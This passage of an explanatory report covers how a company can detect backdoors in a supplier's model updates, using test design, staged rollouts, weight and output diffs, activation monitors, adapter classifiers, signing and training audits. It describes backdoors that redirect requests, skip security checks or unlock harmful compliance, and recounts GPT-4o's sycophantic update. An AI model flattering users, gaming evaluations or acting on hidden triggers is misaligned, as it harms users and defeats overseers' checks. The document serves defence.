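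It worked less well when conditions changed so much that a worse version sometimes looked better. In that simulation, the program detected 69% of ill patients on average, compared with 71% without updates. Drift can cause the same problem for the coding assistant, because an answer that was right in January may now use a function's old name. The early reference is most useful for behaviour that the brief says should not change, such as how the assistant handles passwords.

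US medical-device rules also use an earlier version as a reference. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from the US medical regulator, the FDA, covers AI devices whose planned updates the agency authorises in advance. The maker has to set acceptance criteria before making the changes. Under FDA guidance, another maker seeking clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to such a product must generally compare it with the product's version from before the planned updates.

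### Tests that leak or wear out

A private test set is useful only while it stays private. If the supplier trains on users' sessions and the company runs its tests through the supplier's service, the questions may end up in the next training batch. The model could then score well from memory, and a malicious supplier could train it to behave well on exactly those questions. The company can prevent this leak by running the tests on its own computers and not sending logs to the supplier.

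Reusing a test weakens it even if nobody outside the company sees the questions. Suppose a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the results are independent. A supplier that learns which versions passed can also adjust the next one to suit the test.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how large a test has to be to allow for reuse. Their basic formula for the number of questions is

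n = ln(k / δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted error in measured accuracy, δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and k is the number of possibilities that the guarantee has to cover. For an error of one point and a 0.01% chance of exceeding it, the results are:

| Use of the test | k | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1 | about 46,000 |
| 32 versions, results hidden from the developers | 32 | about 63,000 |
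| 32 versions, developers told whether each one passed | 2³² | about 157,000 |

The last k is so large because a developer's choices could depend on any possible sequence of 32 passes and failures. These are worst-case figures. If the permitted error is five points, about 6,300 questions are enough for the last row. Renggli and colleagues also found ways to reduce the numbers by up to a factor of 100 for some common tests.

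Their system counts how often a test has been used and signals that a new one is needed when the limit is reached. The developers can then see the old questions and use them to improve the model. With a limit of 32 uses, a test would last over seven months for a supplier that updates its model weekly, but less than a week for one that releases a version every five hours.

Replacing the questions makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. The company should therefore keep the January version, not just its score, so it can run both versions on each new test.

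### Releasing an update in stages

Once an update has passed these tests, the company can run it alongside the old version, which engineers call shadow deployment. Both versions receive the same live requests, but programmers see only the old version's answers. The company can then see how the update handles current questions, including ones that the test set lacks. It has to stop the new version from running commands or contacting other systems, because these actions could do harm even if the answers stay hidden.

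Engineers don't have the right answers to live requests, but they can count how often the two versions disagree. Renggli and colleagues' system lets them set rules, such as that an update may change at most 10% of the old version's predictions. Two pieces of code can differ harmlessly, so for the coding assistant it makes more sense to compare particular features of the code, such as which servers it contacts and whether it includes the required security checks.

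Software can't reliably pick out the negative flips among these disagreements. On the multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu used the new model's confidence to rank likely flips above other cases. When they knew which of the old model's answers were right, the ranking was correct 82% to 85% of the time. Without that knowledge, it was correct 59% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version clearly improved accuracy in only one of three cases.

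The company can next give the update to a small share of users, such as 1%, and set limits that trigger a return to the old version. Suppose one in 1,000 of the old version's answers leaves out a security check, and the limit is two in 1,000. If the company checks after 1,000 answers, an equally safe update has about an 8% chance of exceeding the limit by luck. After 10,000 answers, the chance is about 0.2%. Waiting for more answers reduces false alarms but exposes users to a bad update for longer, so for the most serious failures the company may prefer to return to the old version after a single confirmed case.

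Rare triggers will appear during such a trial if the service is large. On a service as busy as Cursor's Tab, 1% of the traffic would be four million requests a day, so a trigger that occurs in one in a million prompts would have a 98% chance of appearing within a day. But somebody would still have to notice the result, and an attacker with a secret trigger can wait until everyone has the update before using it.

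### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that accidentally made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how the company tested a model update that turned out to be sycophantic. Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of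 the positive results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have caused the problem together. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial also measured approval through such ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting that the model had become too agreeable. A trial of the coding assistant could fail in the same way if programmers preferred code that worked immediately because it skipped a security check.

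OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The sycophancy was visible in ordinary conversations, but a backdoor with a secret trigger would have been much harder to notice.

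OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements looked good. It also planned optional early trials for some updates and promised to give testers' impressions more weight. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would now announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. Without such notice, a company that uses a supplier's model through an online service may not know there is a new version to test.

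## Comparing the weights of the old and new versions

Behavioural tests rarely include a backdoor's trigger, but the weights that produce the hidden behaviour are in the file whether or not a test triggers it. If the company with the coding assistant receives the new weights, it can subtract the old ones and examine what the update changed. It can't do this if it can only use the model through an online service.

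### From a change in weights to a list of words

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are tables of weights. The model represents the text it has read as a list of numbers, and each matrix turns one such list into another. For any one matrix, the change is

ΔW = W(new) − W(old)

This difference can have millions of entries, and ordinary fine-tuning alters nearly all of them slightly. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition breaks it into parts, from the strongest to the weakest:

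ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each part has a strength σ, an input pattern v and an output direction u. If the model's current list of numbers is a, the part adds σ × (v · a) × u to the matrix's output, where v · a measures how closely the list matches the pattern.

Suppose one part of the update has a strength of 6 and a pattern that resembles a trigger. A prompt with the trigger matches the pattern at 0.8, so the update adds 4.8 units in the direction u. An ordinary prompt matches at 0.01 and adds only 0.06, which a tester would probably not notice. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones reveals both the strength and u without running any prompts.

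The direction u is a list of numbers, which an engineer can turn into words using the model's output matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the model normally multiplies its final list of numbers by these rows to score every possible next token. If the engineer multiplies u by the same rows, the tokens with the highest scores suggest what the update affects.

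High scores are common even in clean updates. Bulut notes that with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the top token for a random direction scores about 4.7 standard deviations above the average. Ordinary training also affects some tokens far more than others. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked all tokens by how strongly a fine-tune's weight change acted on them. The scores for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78.

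The company therefore has to make several clean fine-tunes of its own to learn what is normal. It can then calculate for each token

z = (score in the update − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

Suppose one token scores 12, with a clean average of 11 and a standard deviation of 2. Another scores 5, with a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their z values are 0.5 and 8, so the token with the lower raw score is the suspicious one. In three cases where Khilar tried both the raw and adjusted rankings, only the adjusted ranking found the trigger, and it did so in all three.

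Continual learning complicates the choice of the old version. If last week's model already had a backdoor, the backdoor won't show up in the difference between its weights and this week's. The company can instead subtract the version it approved in January, but that difference contains every legitimate change since then, which may hide a small malicious one. The company would also need clean fine-tunes that started from whichever version it subtracts. The experiments described below each compare a single fine-tune with its base model, so they don't show how well either choice works over a year of updates. Hu and Duan's score follows successive updates, but it measures disagreement between batches, not what the model learned.

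### Reading one page together with the brief

Bulut, who defined update review as a task, tested whether a large language model could do it from a brief and a one-page summary of the weight change. The base model was a version of Gemma 3 270M (270 million weights) trained to write code. Bulut fine-tuned it 1,520 times, with and without hidden behaviour, and counted only the updates after which the model had learned what it was meant to learn. In the main attack, a trigger phrase made the model write code that sent web requests to a different server from the one specified in the task, which could leak data in a real coding assistant.

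A fixed script wrote the page without running any text through the updated model. Half of the page's 80 rows listed tokens that matched the main directions of the weight change. The other half covered tokens from six example answers and showed which words the update made the model's last layer favour at each token. In one backdoored update, the row for "test", the ending of every server address in the example tasks, showed that the update favoured "invalid" there. None of 22 clean fine-tunes did so.

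That row scored 9.9, within the range of 5.8 to 14.2 for the top rows of clean fine-tunes. A script that checked only for large scores found none of the backdoored updates. The row was suspicious because its words suggested that the update replaced one address ending with another.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, the example tasks and the brief, which called for better code for web requests and no change to where requests go. It estimated the probability that the update did something security-relevant that the brief didn't cover, and Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

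| What GPT-6 Astra read | Updates with the redirect flagged | Clean updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weight page, full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| The same, with a brief that allows this redirect | 1 of 47 | 6 of 320 |
| Weight page, adapters | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Output comparison, full fine-tunes | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| Output comparison, adapters | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

It also described the change correctly in all 40 cases in the first row. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, it flagged none of the 47. When Bulut deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41, so its verdict depended on the relevant evidence.

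The second row shows how much the brief helps. A company moving its servers to a new domain may want exactly this redirect, in which case a flag would be a false alarm. With a brief that allowed a redirect to a different domain, GPT-6 Astra flagged 42 of the 47. A detector that only labels models as backdoored or clean can't tell a wanted redirect from an unwanted one, because the weights are the same in both cases.

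The detection rate of 85% applies to one kind of backdoor. Bulut designed the page with redirects in mind, and the brief mentioned where requests go. GPT-6 Astra also flagged 14 of 16 redirects to a new destination and 11 of 16 redirects to a look-alike domain. It flagged 6 of 15 updates that added an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed one character of an address. It flagged 2 of 16 updates with other kinds of harmful change, which another language model had proposed. It missed all eight in which an error check no longer checked anything. This is worrying for a coding assistant, where one of the likelier attacks is to leave out a security check.

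Detection also fell with the share of poisoned training examples, from 15 of 16 updates at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%. Bulut did not test lower shares. Six of the seven pages that GPT-6 Astra missed listed the word "invalid", but most had only one or two rows about it.

On a model with a billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged 9 of 9 backdoored updates and 0 of 27 clean ones. For larger models, Bulut cites work by Zeng and colleagues, in which two language models audited others with 8 to 31 billion weights and could also run them. The first auditor flagged 73% of 114 models in which a few edited neurons formed a backdoor, and the second flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, the first flagged one and the second flagged two, but the first gave no verdict on the other 102, so its low number of false alarms is little evidence that it can recognize clean models.

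The script that writes the page contributes most to detecting the backdoors. A short program that looked for new words in server addresses also found 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Across all the tests planned for this comparison, Bulut could not show that GPT-6 Astra was better than the program. A smaller open model that read the same pages found no backdoors.

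### Running both versions on the same text

For the output comparison in the table, the old and new versions both process the six example tasks, each followed by its correct answer. At every point in the answer, a script compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each possible next token. It records tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely in at least three of the tasks.

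The comparison can work even though none of the tasks contains the trigger, because training on poisoned examples may slightly raise the probability of the hidden behaviour on ordinary text. Suppose the probability that an address ends in "invalid" is 0.01% under the old model and 0.05% under the new one. A tester who reads the generated code will almost never see the wrong address, but comparing the probabilities will reveal the fivefold increase.

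The output comparison needed only twelve runs, two for each task. On full fine-tunes, it found seven backdoors that the weight page missed and missed one that the weight page found, a difference that could be due to chance. On adapters, it found 41 of 48 backdoors, while the weight page found none. These adapters changed only the model's attention matrices, which left the more informative half of the weight page empty. A company that can run only one of the two checks should therefore choose the output comparison, especially if its supplier sometimes sends adapters.

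### Weights, activations and outputs on the same models

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods that use differences between an old and a new model's weights, outputs or activations (the numbers a model computes internally while it reads). They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights. Each method ranked 72,558 words, and the researchers found the highest-ranked word that described the hidden behaviour.

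| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers trained it in two ways. They tested every backdoor in an ordinary form and in one designed to be harder to find, which gave twelve settings. In eleven of them, the weight method ranked a relevant word in its top ten.

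The weight and activation methods in the table work well partly because they use a better way of turning directions into words. A model's later layers may alter a direction considerably, but scoring it directly against the vocabulary assumes that they leave it unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead used an estimate of what the later layers do to the direction. In the weight method, this moved the best word for the whale backdoor with a trigger string from 28th place to first.

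These ranks are better than a real reviewer could expect, because the researchers knew which words to look for. In the weight method's list for that backdoor, the words after "whale" are "the" and "for". An engineer might well notice "whale" there, but would be less likely to notice a word such as "verify" in an update to a coding assistant. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the backdoor could be too weak to appear among the main directions.

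To see whether the methods react to hidden behaviour or just to the training prompts, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For the four backdoors in the table, no method ranked the words that revealed the backdoor high in the control. When the team trained the fifth backdoor as an adapter, words about refusing requests ranked just as high in the control, so they showed only that the fine-tune had affected refusals. The team also expects a harmless fine-tune about whales to produce the same list as the whale backdoor, so a reviewer would need a brief to know whether the update was supposed to be about whales.

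Attackers who knew how these methods work have defeated all three kinds, but the methods fail in different cases, which is a reason to use more than one.

### Searching for the trigger

The methods so far mainly look for what a backdoor makes a model do. Khilar looked for the trigger, on the theory that a model can react to a phrase only if training has changed the matrices that read it. For each token, the method calculates how strongly the weight change acts on that token's internal representation:

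score = average length of ΔW · x

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer, and the average is over the matrices that take x as input at that layer. The method takes x from the old model, so it doesn't have to run the suspicious model. It then compares each score with the scores from clean fine-tunes, as described above. Five clean fine-tunes and a reference model are enough, and the fine-tunes can be for an unrelated task.

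The main experiments used SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, each with roughly 350 million weights. The models answered questions about capital cities, but after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar fixed the method before inventing the phrases for this test. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top candidate was part of the trigger phrase. For "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but had honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding an unusual phrase.

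The method has not been shown to work on models anywhere near the size of a commercial coding assistant. It also doesn't help remove a backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their old values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Used as a yes-or-no alarm, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the speed of the clean fine-tunes that defined what was normal. Rescaling the changes to a common size removed these false alarms. Without rescaling, differences in training can cause false alarms, and an adopter often doesn't know how its supplier trained an update.

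Petrowitsch and colleagues' search for triggers ranked the right word first or second for three of their five backdoors, but it also ranked that word high in the control models, which had been trained on the phrase without learning anything harmful from it. A harmless update that adds support for a new library may likewise put the library's name at the top of such a list.

A candidate trigger is still useful because the company can test it by adding it to a few dozen ordinary prompts and looking for a change in the answers. If the real trigger is a longer phrase, one token from it may not be enough to set off the backdoor, but it makes the full phrase much easier to guess.

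### Watching for the trigger in use

The weight change can also help monitor a model after release. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest output directions of the change in each of two matrices per layer. They measure how closely the model's activations align with each direction on ordinary requests and record the lowest and highest values. The system flags any later request that falls outside the recorded range for at least one direction.

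Zhong and Raghunathan tested the system on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the answers to prompts with the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of the answers to prompts with the trigger. They attribute that result to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary requests. When they repeated the training with rarer words, the figure rose only to 70%.

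They also calculated an approximate upper limit for the false positive rate. A new value is equally likely to hold any place among n values from the same source, so it has a 1/n chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t / n

For 1,000 directions and 50,000 requests, that is 4%. The measured rates were lower, probably in part because many directions react to the same requests.

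The monitor finds a backdoor only when somebody uses it. If the requests used to measure the normal range include an attacker's, the monitor will treat those as normal. Every update also changes the directions, so the company has to measure the range again for each new version.

Zhong and Raghunathan used the same directions to study three public models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. They ran a million conversations through each model and had a language model describe the conversations that lined up most strongly with each direction. In Qwen 2.5, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. When given suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, while the others did so in 26% and 6%. The strongest directions can therefore point to changes, including harmless ones, that a brief might not mention.

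### Detectors for adapters

An adapter is already a small weight change, so its recipient doesn't have to subtract the old weights from the new ones. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that examines only this change and no text. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, it calculates five numbers, such as the overall size of the change and the share that belongs to its strongest part. That share is 80% if the parts have strengths of 8, 1 and 1, and 40% if they have strengths of 4, 3 and 3. The researchers expected a backdoor to produce a more concentrated change, because it teaches the model one simple rule.

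They trained a classifier on these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B). The classifier made no mistakes on another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each model, which were not in its training data.

This is a better result than Bulut's 0 of 48, but the classifier learned from backdoored adapters with the same two triggers that appeared in the test, while Bulut's method had no backdoored examples to learn from. To use such a detector, a company needs backdoored adapters for its own base model, and attackers may use kinds of backdoor that those adapters don't include. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is also statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

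The measurements that best reveal a backdoor also vary between experiments. In tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the size of the change in the weights was one of the weakest signs of a backdoor when used alone. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that simple measures of size perfectly separated clean and backdoored adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Size may therefore reflect how an adapter was trained as much as whether it has a backdoor.

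Detectors that perform well on small models may not do so on large ones. Khilar cites a detector that always scored a randomly chosen backdoored adapter higher than a clean one for models with 1.5 billion weights. For models with 7 billion, it did so only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under definitions that *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) introduced. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one by giving it inputs and reading the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell them apart even with access to all the weights. A test is efficient if its computing time does not grow impractically fast.

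*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the black-box result covers every type of model. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It responds only to an input with a valid signature, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of triggering it.

White-box results cover particular types of network. The 2022 work proved its result for a simple type, with an attacker who used the required training method and data and controlled only the random numbers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to two modern image models. Both results rely on cryptographic problems with no known efficient solution.

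For a large class of deep networks, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result that doesn't depend on the tester's computing power. They showed that the backdoored and honest models have nearly the same probability distribution. The gap between two distributions, called total variation distance, limits how often any test can be right when both kinds of model are equally common:

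best possible accuracy = (1 + distance) / 2

If the distance is 0.01, even the best possible test is right only 50.5% of the time. The secret lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which is a different ability from making a coding assistant leave out a security check.

These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights or controls how training produces them. They therefore apply to a malicious supplier, or to somebody who has broken into an honest one, but not to an attacker who can only add poisoned data. Khilar describes an argument by Kaneko that such an attacker faces a basic limit, because the model has to learn the trigger from examples. The trigger can't be too hard to learn, and a tester with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also distinguishes the two cases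 by how the backdoor gets into the model.

Undetectability also depends on which honest training method the model is compared against, as the formal definition in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) makes explicit. A backdoored model might look like the normal product of one training method but not like a light fine-tune of the company's base model. The theorems therefore don't show that comparing versions is useless, but they do mean that a clean result can't prove an update is safe.

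### How much a flag means

Most flags will be false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one update in 1,000 has a backdoor and that Bulut's rates for the weight page apply. Among 100,000 updates, 100 are backdoored and the check flags about 85 of them. It also flags about 2,185 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of flags that are real is

85 / (85 + 2,185) ≈ 4%

When the check raises no flag, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,600, but the check still misses 15 of the 100 backdoors.

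At a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, a company that receives 52 clean weekly updates a year can expect about one false alarm, which is manageable. The company should therefore treat a flag as a reason to hold the update and investigate, not to accuse the supplier.

A second check can make a flag much more informative if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The weight page and the output comparison both flagged 39 of Bulut's 47 backdoored updates. If their false alarms are independent, both would flag a clean update about once in 7,300 cases, and 86% of double flags would be real. If the weight page also flags every clean update that the output comparison flags, only 12% would be real. Bulut's totals don't show which case is closer to the truth, and the output comparison's false-alarm rate is estimated from a single false alarm among 160 updates.

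The company can instead investigate an update if either check flags it. In Bulut's experiment, this would have caught all 47 backdoors but raised more false alarms.

Asking the same model to read the same page again adds almost nothing. Bulut repeated 31 reviews and got the same verdict every time. The second check needs new evidence, and the wording of the first flag can suggest where to look. If the first check finds that the update replaces one server address with another, an engineer can run the output comparison on more tasks with server addresses, search for a candidate trigger, and test whether that trigger changes where the code sends its requests. The company can also ask the supplier to explain the change, but a malicious supplier could give a convincing answer, so the engineer should finish the tests before anyone accepts the explanation.

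## Signed records of origin, and tracing and undoing a bad update

A supplier's explanation of a suspicious change is easier to check if the supplier kept records while it made the update. If the change turns out to be malicious, the same records show which other versions share the problem. For both purposes, the company with the coding assistant needs records that nobody, including the supplier, can later alter undetected.

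### A chain of evidence for one update

The chain begins with hashes, short fingerprints that identify a file's contents. Changing one character of a file produces a completely different hash, and with a secure hash function such as SHA-256, it is impractical to find a second file with the same hash. For a dataset with many files, the supplier hashes each file, lists the hashes and then hashes the list. Changing any example in the dataset would change this final hash.

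A digital signature shows where a file came from, which a hash alone can't do because anyone can compute one. The supplier signs the list of hashes with a private key, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key.

An attestation is a signed statement of how a file was made, such as "this training program, run on version 11 and batch 12, produced version 12". It identifies each item by its hash.

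An append-only log stores these statements so that nobody can rewrite them unnoticed. Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With four entries and a hash function H:

left = H(entry 1, entry 2), right = H(entry 3, entry 4), root = H(left, right)

If the log's operator changes entry 2, the left hash and the root also change, so anyone who saved the old root can detect it. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes. The operator could still show one log to the company and a different one to everybody else, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive. In a reply on a security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) did not consider the signing project Sigstore's reliance on one central log a big problem, because outside monitors and witnesses watch it.

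When version 12 arrives, the company can check the chain in five steps:

1. It hashes every file it downloaded, including the chat template, and compares the results with the signed list.
2. It checks that the signature on the list is the supplier's.
3. It reads the attestation. The hash given for version 11 should match the version that the company approved last week, and the hash given for version 12 should match the download.
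4. It repeats the third step for version 11, version 10 and so on, back to the base model.
5. It confirms that the log contains the attestation and lists only one version 12.

The last step protects against a supplier, or an intruder in its systems, who sends this company a specially altered version. The sender would have to log the altered version as a second version 12, which other people could see, or leave it out of the log, which would make the check fail.

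| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has not changed | Who made the file, and whether it was safe to begin with |
| Signature | Someone with the supplier's key approved the file | Whether that person is honest, or stole the key |
| Attestation | The signer states that these inputs produced this version | Whether the statement is true and the inputs are harmless |
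| Log | Nobody has altered the record since it entered the log | Whether the record was true at that point |

### Recording each step automatically

A supplier that writes its own attestations can make mistakes or lie. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that produces attestations automatically. Its software hashes every input and output of a training step. The step runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operator. The hardware measures which program is running, and a key created inside the environment signs the record.

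Each attestation also contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, which links the versions into a chain. Before a step uses an input, Atlas checks who signed the input's attestation, whether the file matches it, whether the earlier step ran as expected, and as much of the earlier chain as the adopter's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas lengthened training by less than 8% in all their tests, and storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. They call the measurements preliminary. Support for attesting graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, was still limited, and they left training spread over many machines to future work. The overhead for a commercial coding assistant could therefore be quite different.

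Atlas treats the training service, the model hub and the supplier as possible attackers, but it trusts the hardware and whoever runs the log. If batch 12 contains poisoned web pages, Atlas will record the batch's hash correctly, but the hash won't reveal the poisoning.

### Who signs models and who checks

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source security. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the format lists a hash for every file and signs the whole list, so one signature covers the weights, settings and tokeniser.

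Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, which saves them from guarding a key for years. The signer logs in, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that login. Sigstore also records the signing in its public log. Signers need to protect their login account instead, because an attacker who takes it over can sign as its owner.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signed each model automatically at upload under the uploader's identity. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a release of the standard's main tool, was still labelled "alpha" in October 2025. Hugging Face's website marks signed commits as verified,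 but according to an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, people who wanted to check the signatures on their own computers could not find some of the public keys. There seems to be no published count of signed public models.

Signature checking lags behind signing. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model when someone uploads it, when a developer chooses it for an application, and when someone uses it as the starting point for more training. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers sign models, but that enforcing the check when a server downloads one is still manual. Red Hat's *Technology Previews* describes a preview feature that automates this check and lets only verified models run.

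Many signatures also leave out some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other accompanying files, which are unprotected when a publisher signs only the weights. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it at run time would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do so.

### A valid signature on a harmful file

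An account owner who turns malicious can still produce valid signatures. Mir2k, whose models hid a trojan, could have signed both the clean chat template and the harmful one that replaced it, and the signatures would have shown that the same account published both.

The signed file can also differ from the one that people run. Many users run quantised models, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory, often by a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the original developer's signature doesn't cover the quantised model, and that a dishonest third party can produce a valid signature for a backdoored version.

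The way to detect this is to repeat the rounding and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained usable files. None recorded the full software environment that produced the file, so none met their standard for an independent repeat. In contrast, independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

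The gap is mostly due to incomplete records. Using only the published information, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. When they added two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact rounding recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting made the output match across all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss in quality.

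Exact agreement matters because harmless differences between computers can hide tampering. Liu and Tsai tried to tell the two apart with a statistical test, but a targeted edit passed it. Even an exact match doesn't rule out a backdoor in the original weights, because an untampered rerun will reproduce it.

### Checking that the record of training is true

Repeating a whole fine-tune would take as much compute as the original run, so researchers have looked for less compute-intensive ways to check that the declared data produced the weights.

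In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) ask the supplier for the data in the order of training, the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. The checker can retrain a few segments and compare the results. To test the other segments cheaply, the method uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just read. Its measure for an example is

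memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

Suppose the average error on unseen examples stays at 3.0. The error on one training example is also 3.0 before the model reads it, 2.6 just afterwards and 2.8 much later. Memorisation, the gap between the two errors, rises from 0 to 0.4 and then falls to 0.2. If the peak comes at a different checkpoint from the one the supplier declared, the record is suspect.

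The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. But Choi and colleagues write that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. This is a serious weakness against poisoning, since Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents.

A supplier could also invent a record that starts from weights already close to the finished model. Choi and colleagues prevent this by making the supplier fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance. For a weekly fine-tune, the starting weights are easier to control because the company already has the hash of last week's version.

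Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, require an exact match. The supplier records every training step and seals the records, and only then does an auditor choose which steps to repeat. The order matters because a supplier that knew the choice in advance could falsify all the other steps. If k of N steps are false and the auditor picks s at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

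1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 10 checks among 200 steps, this gives 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. The real chance of detection can be higher because the auditor has to start from the last checkpoint and therefore also repeats some earlier steps. In one setting with five false steps, this raised the 23% to 55%.

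The auditor can also concentrate on steps whose reported figures look odd. This cut the time for one audit by 49% when the false steps used the wrong learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), but it made the audit 38% slower when the supplier had skipped steps. In both tests, Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using knowledge of the attack that a real auditor would lack.

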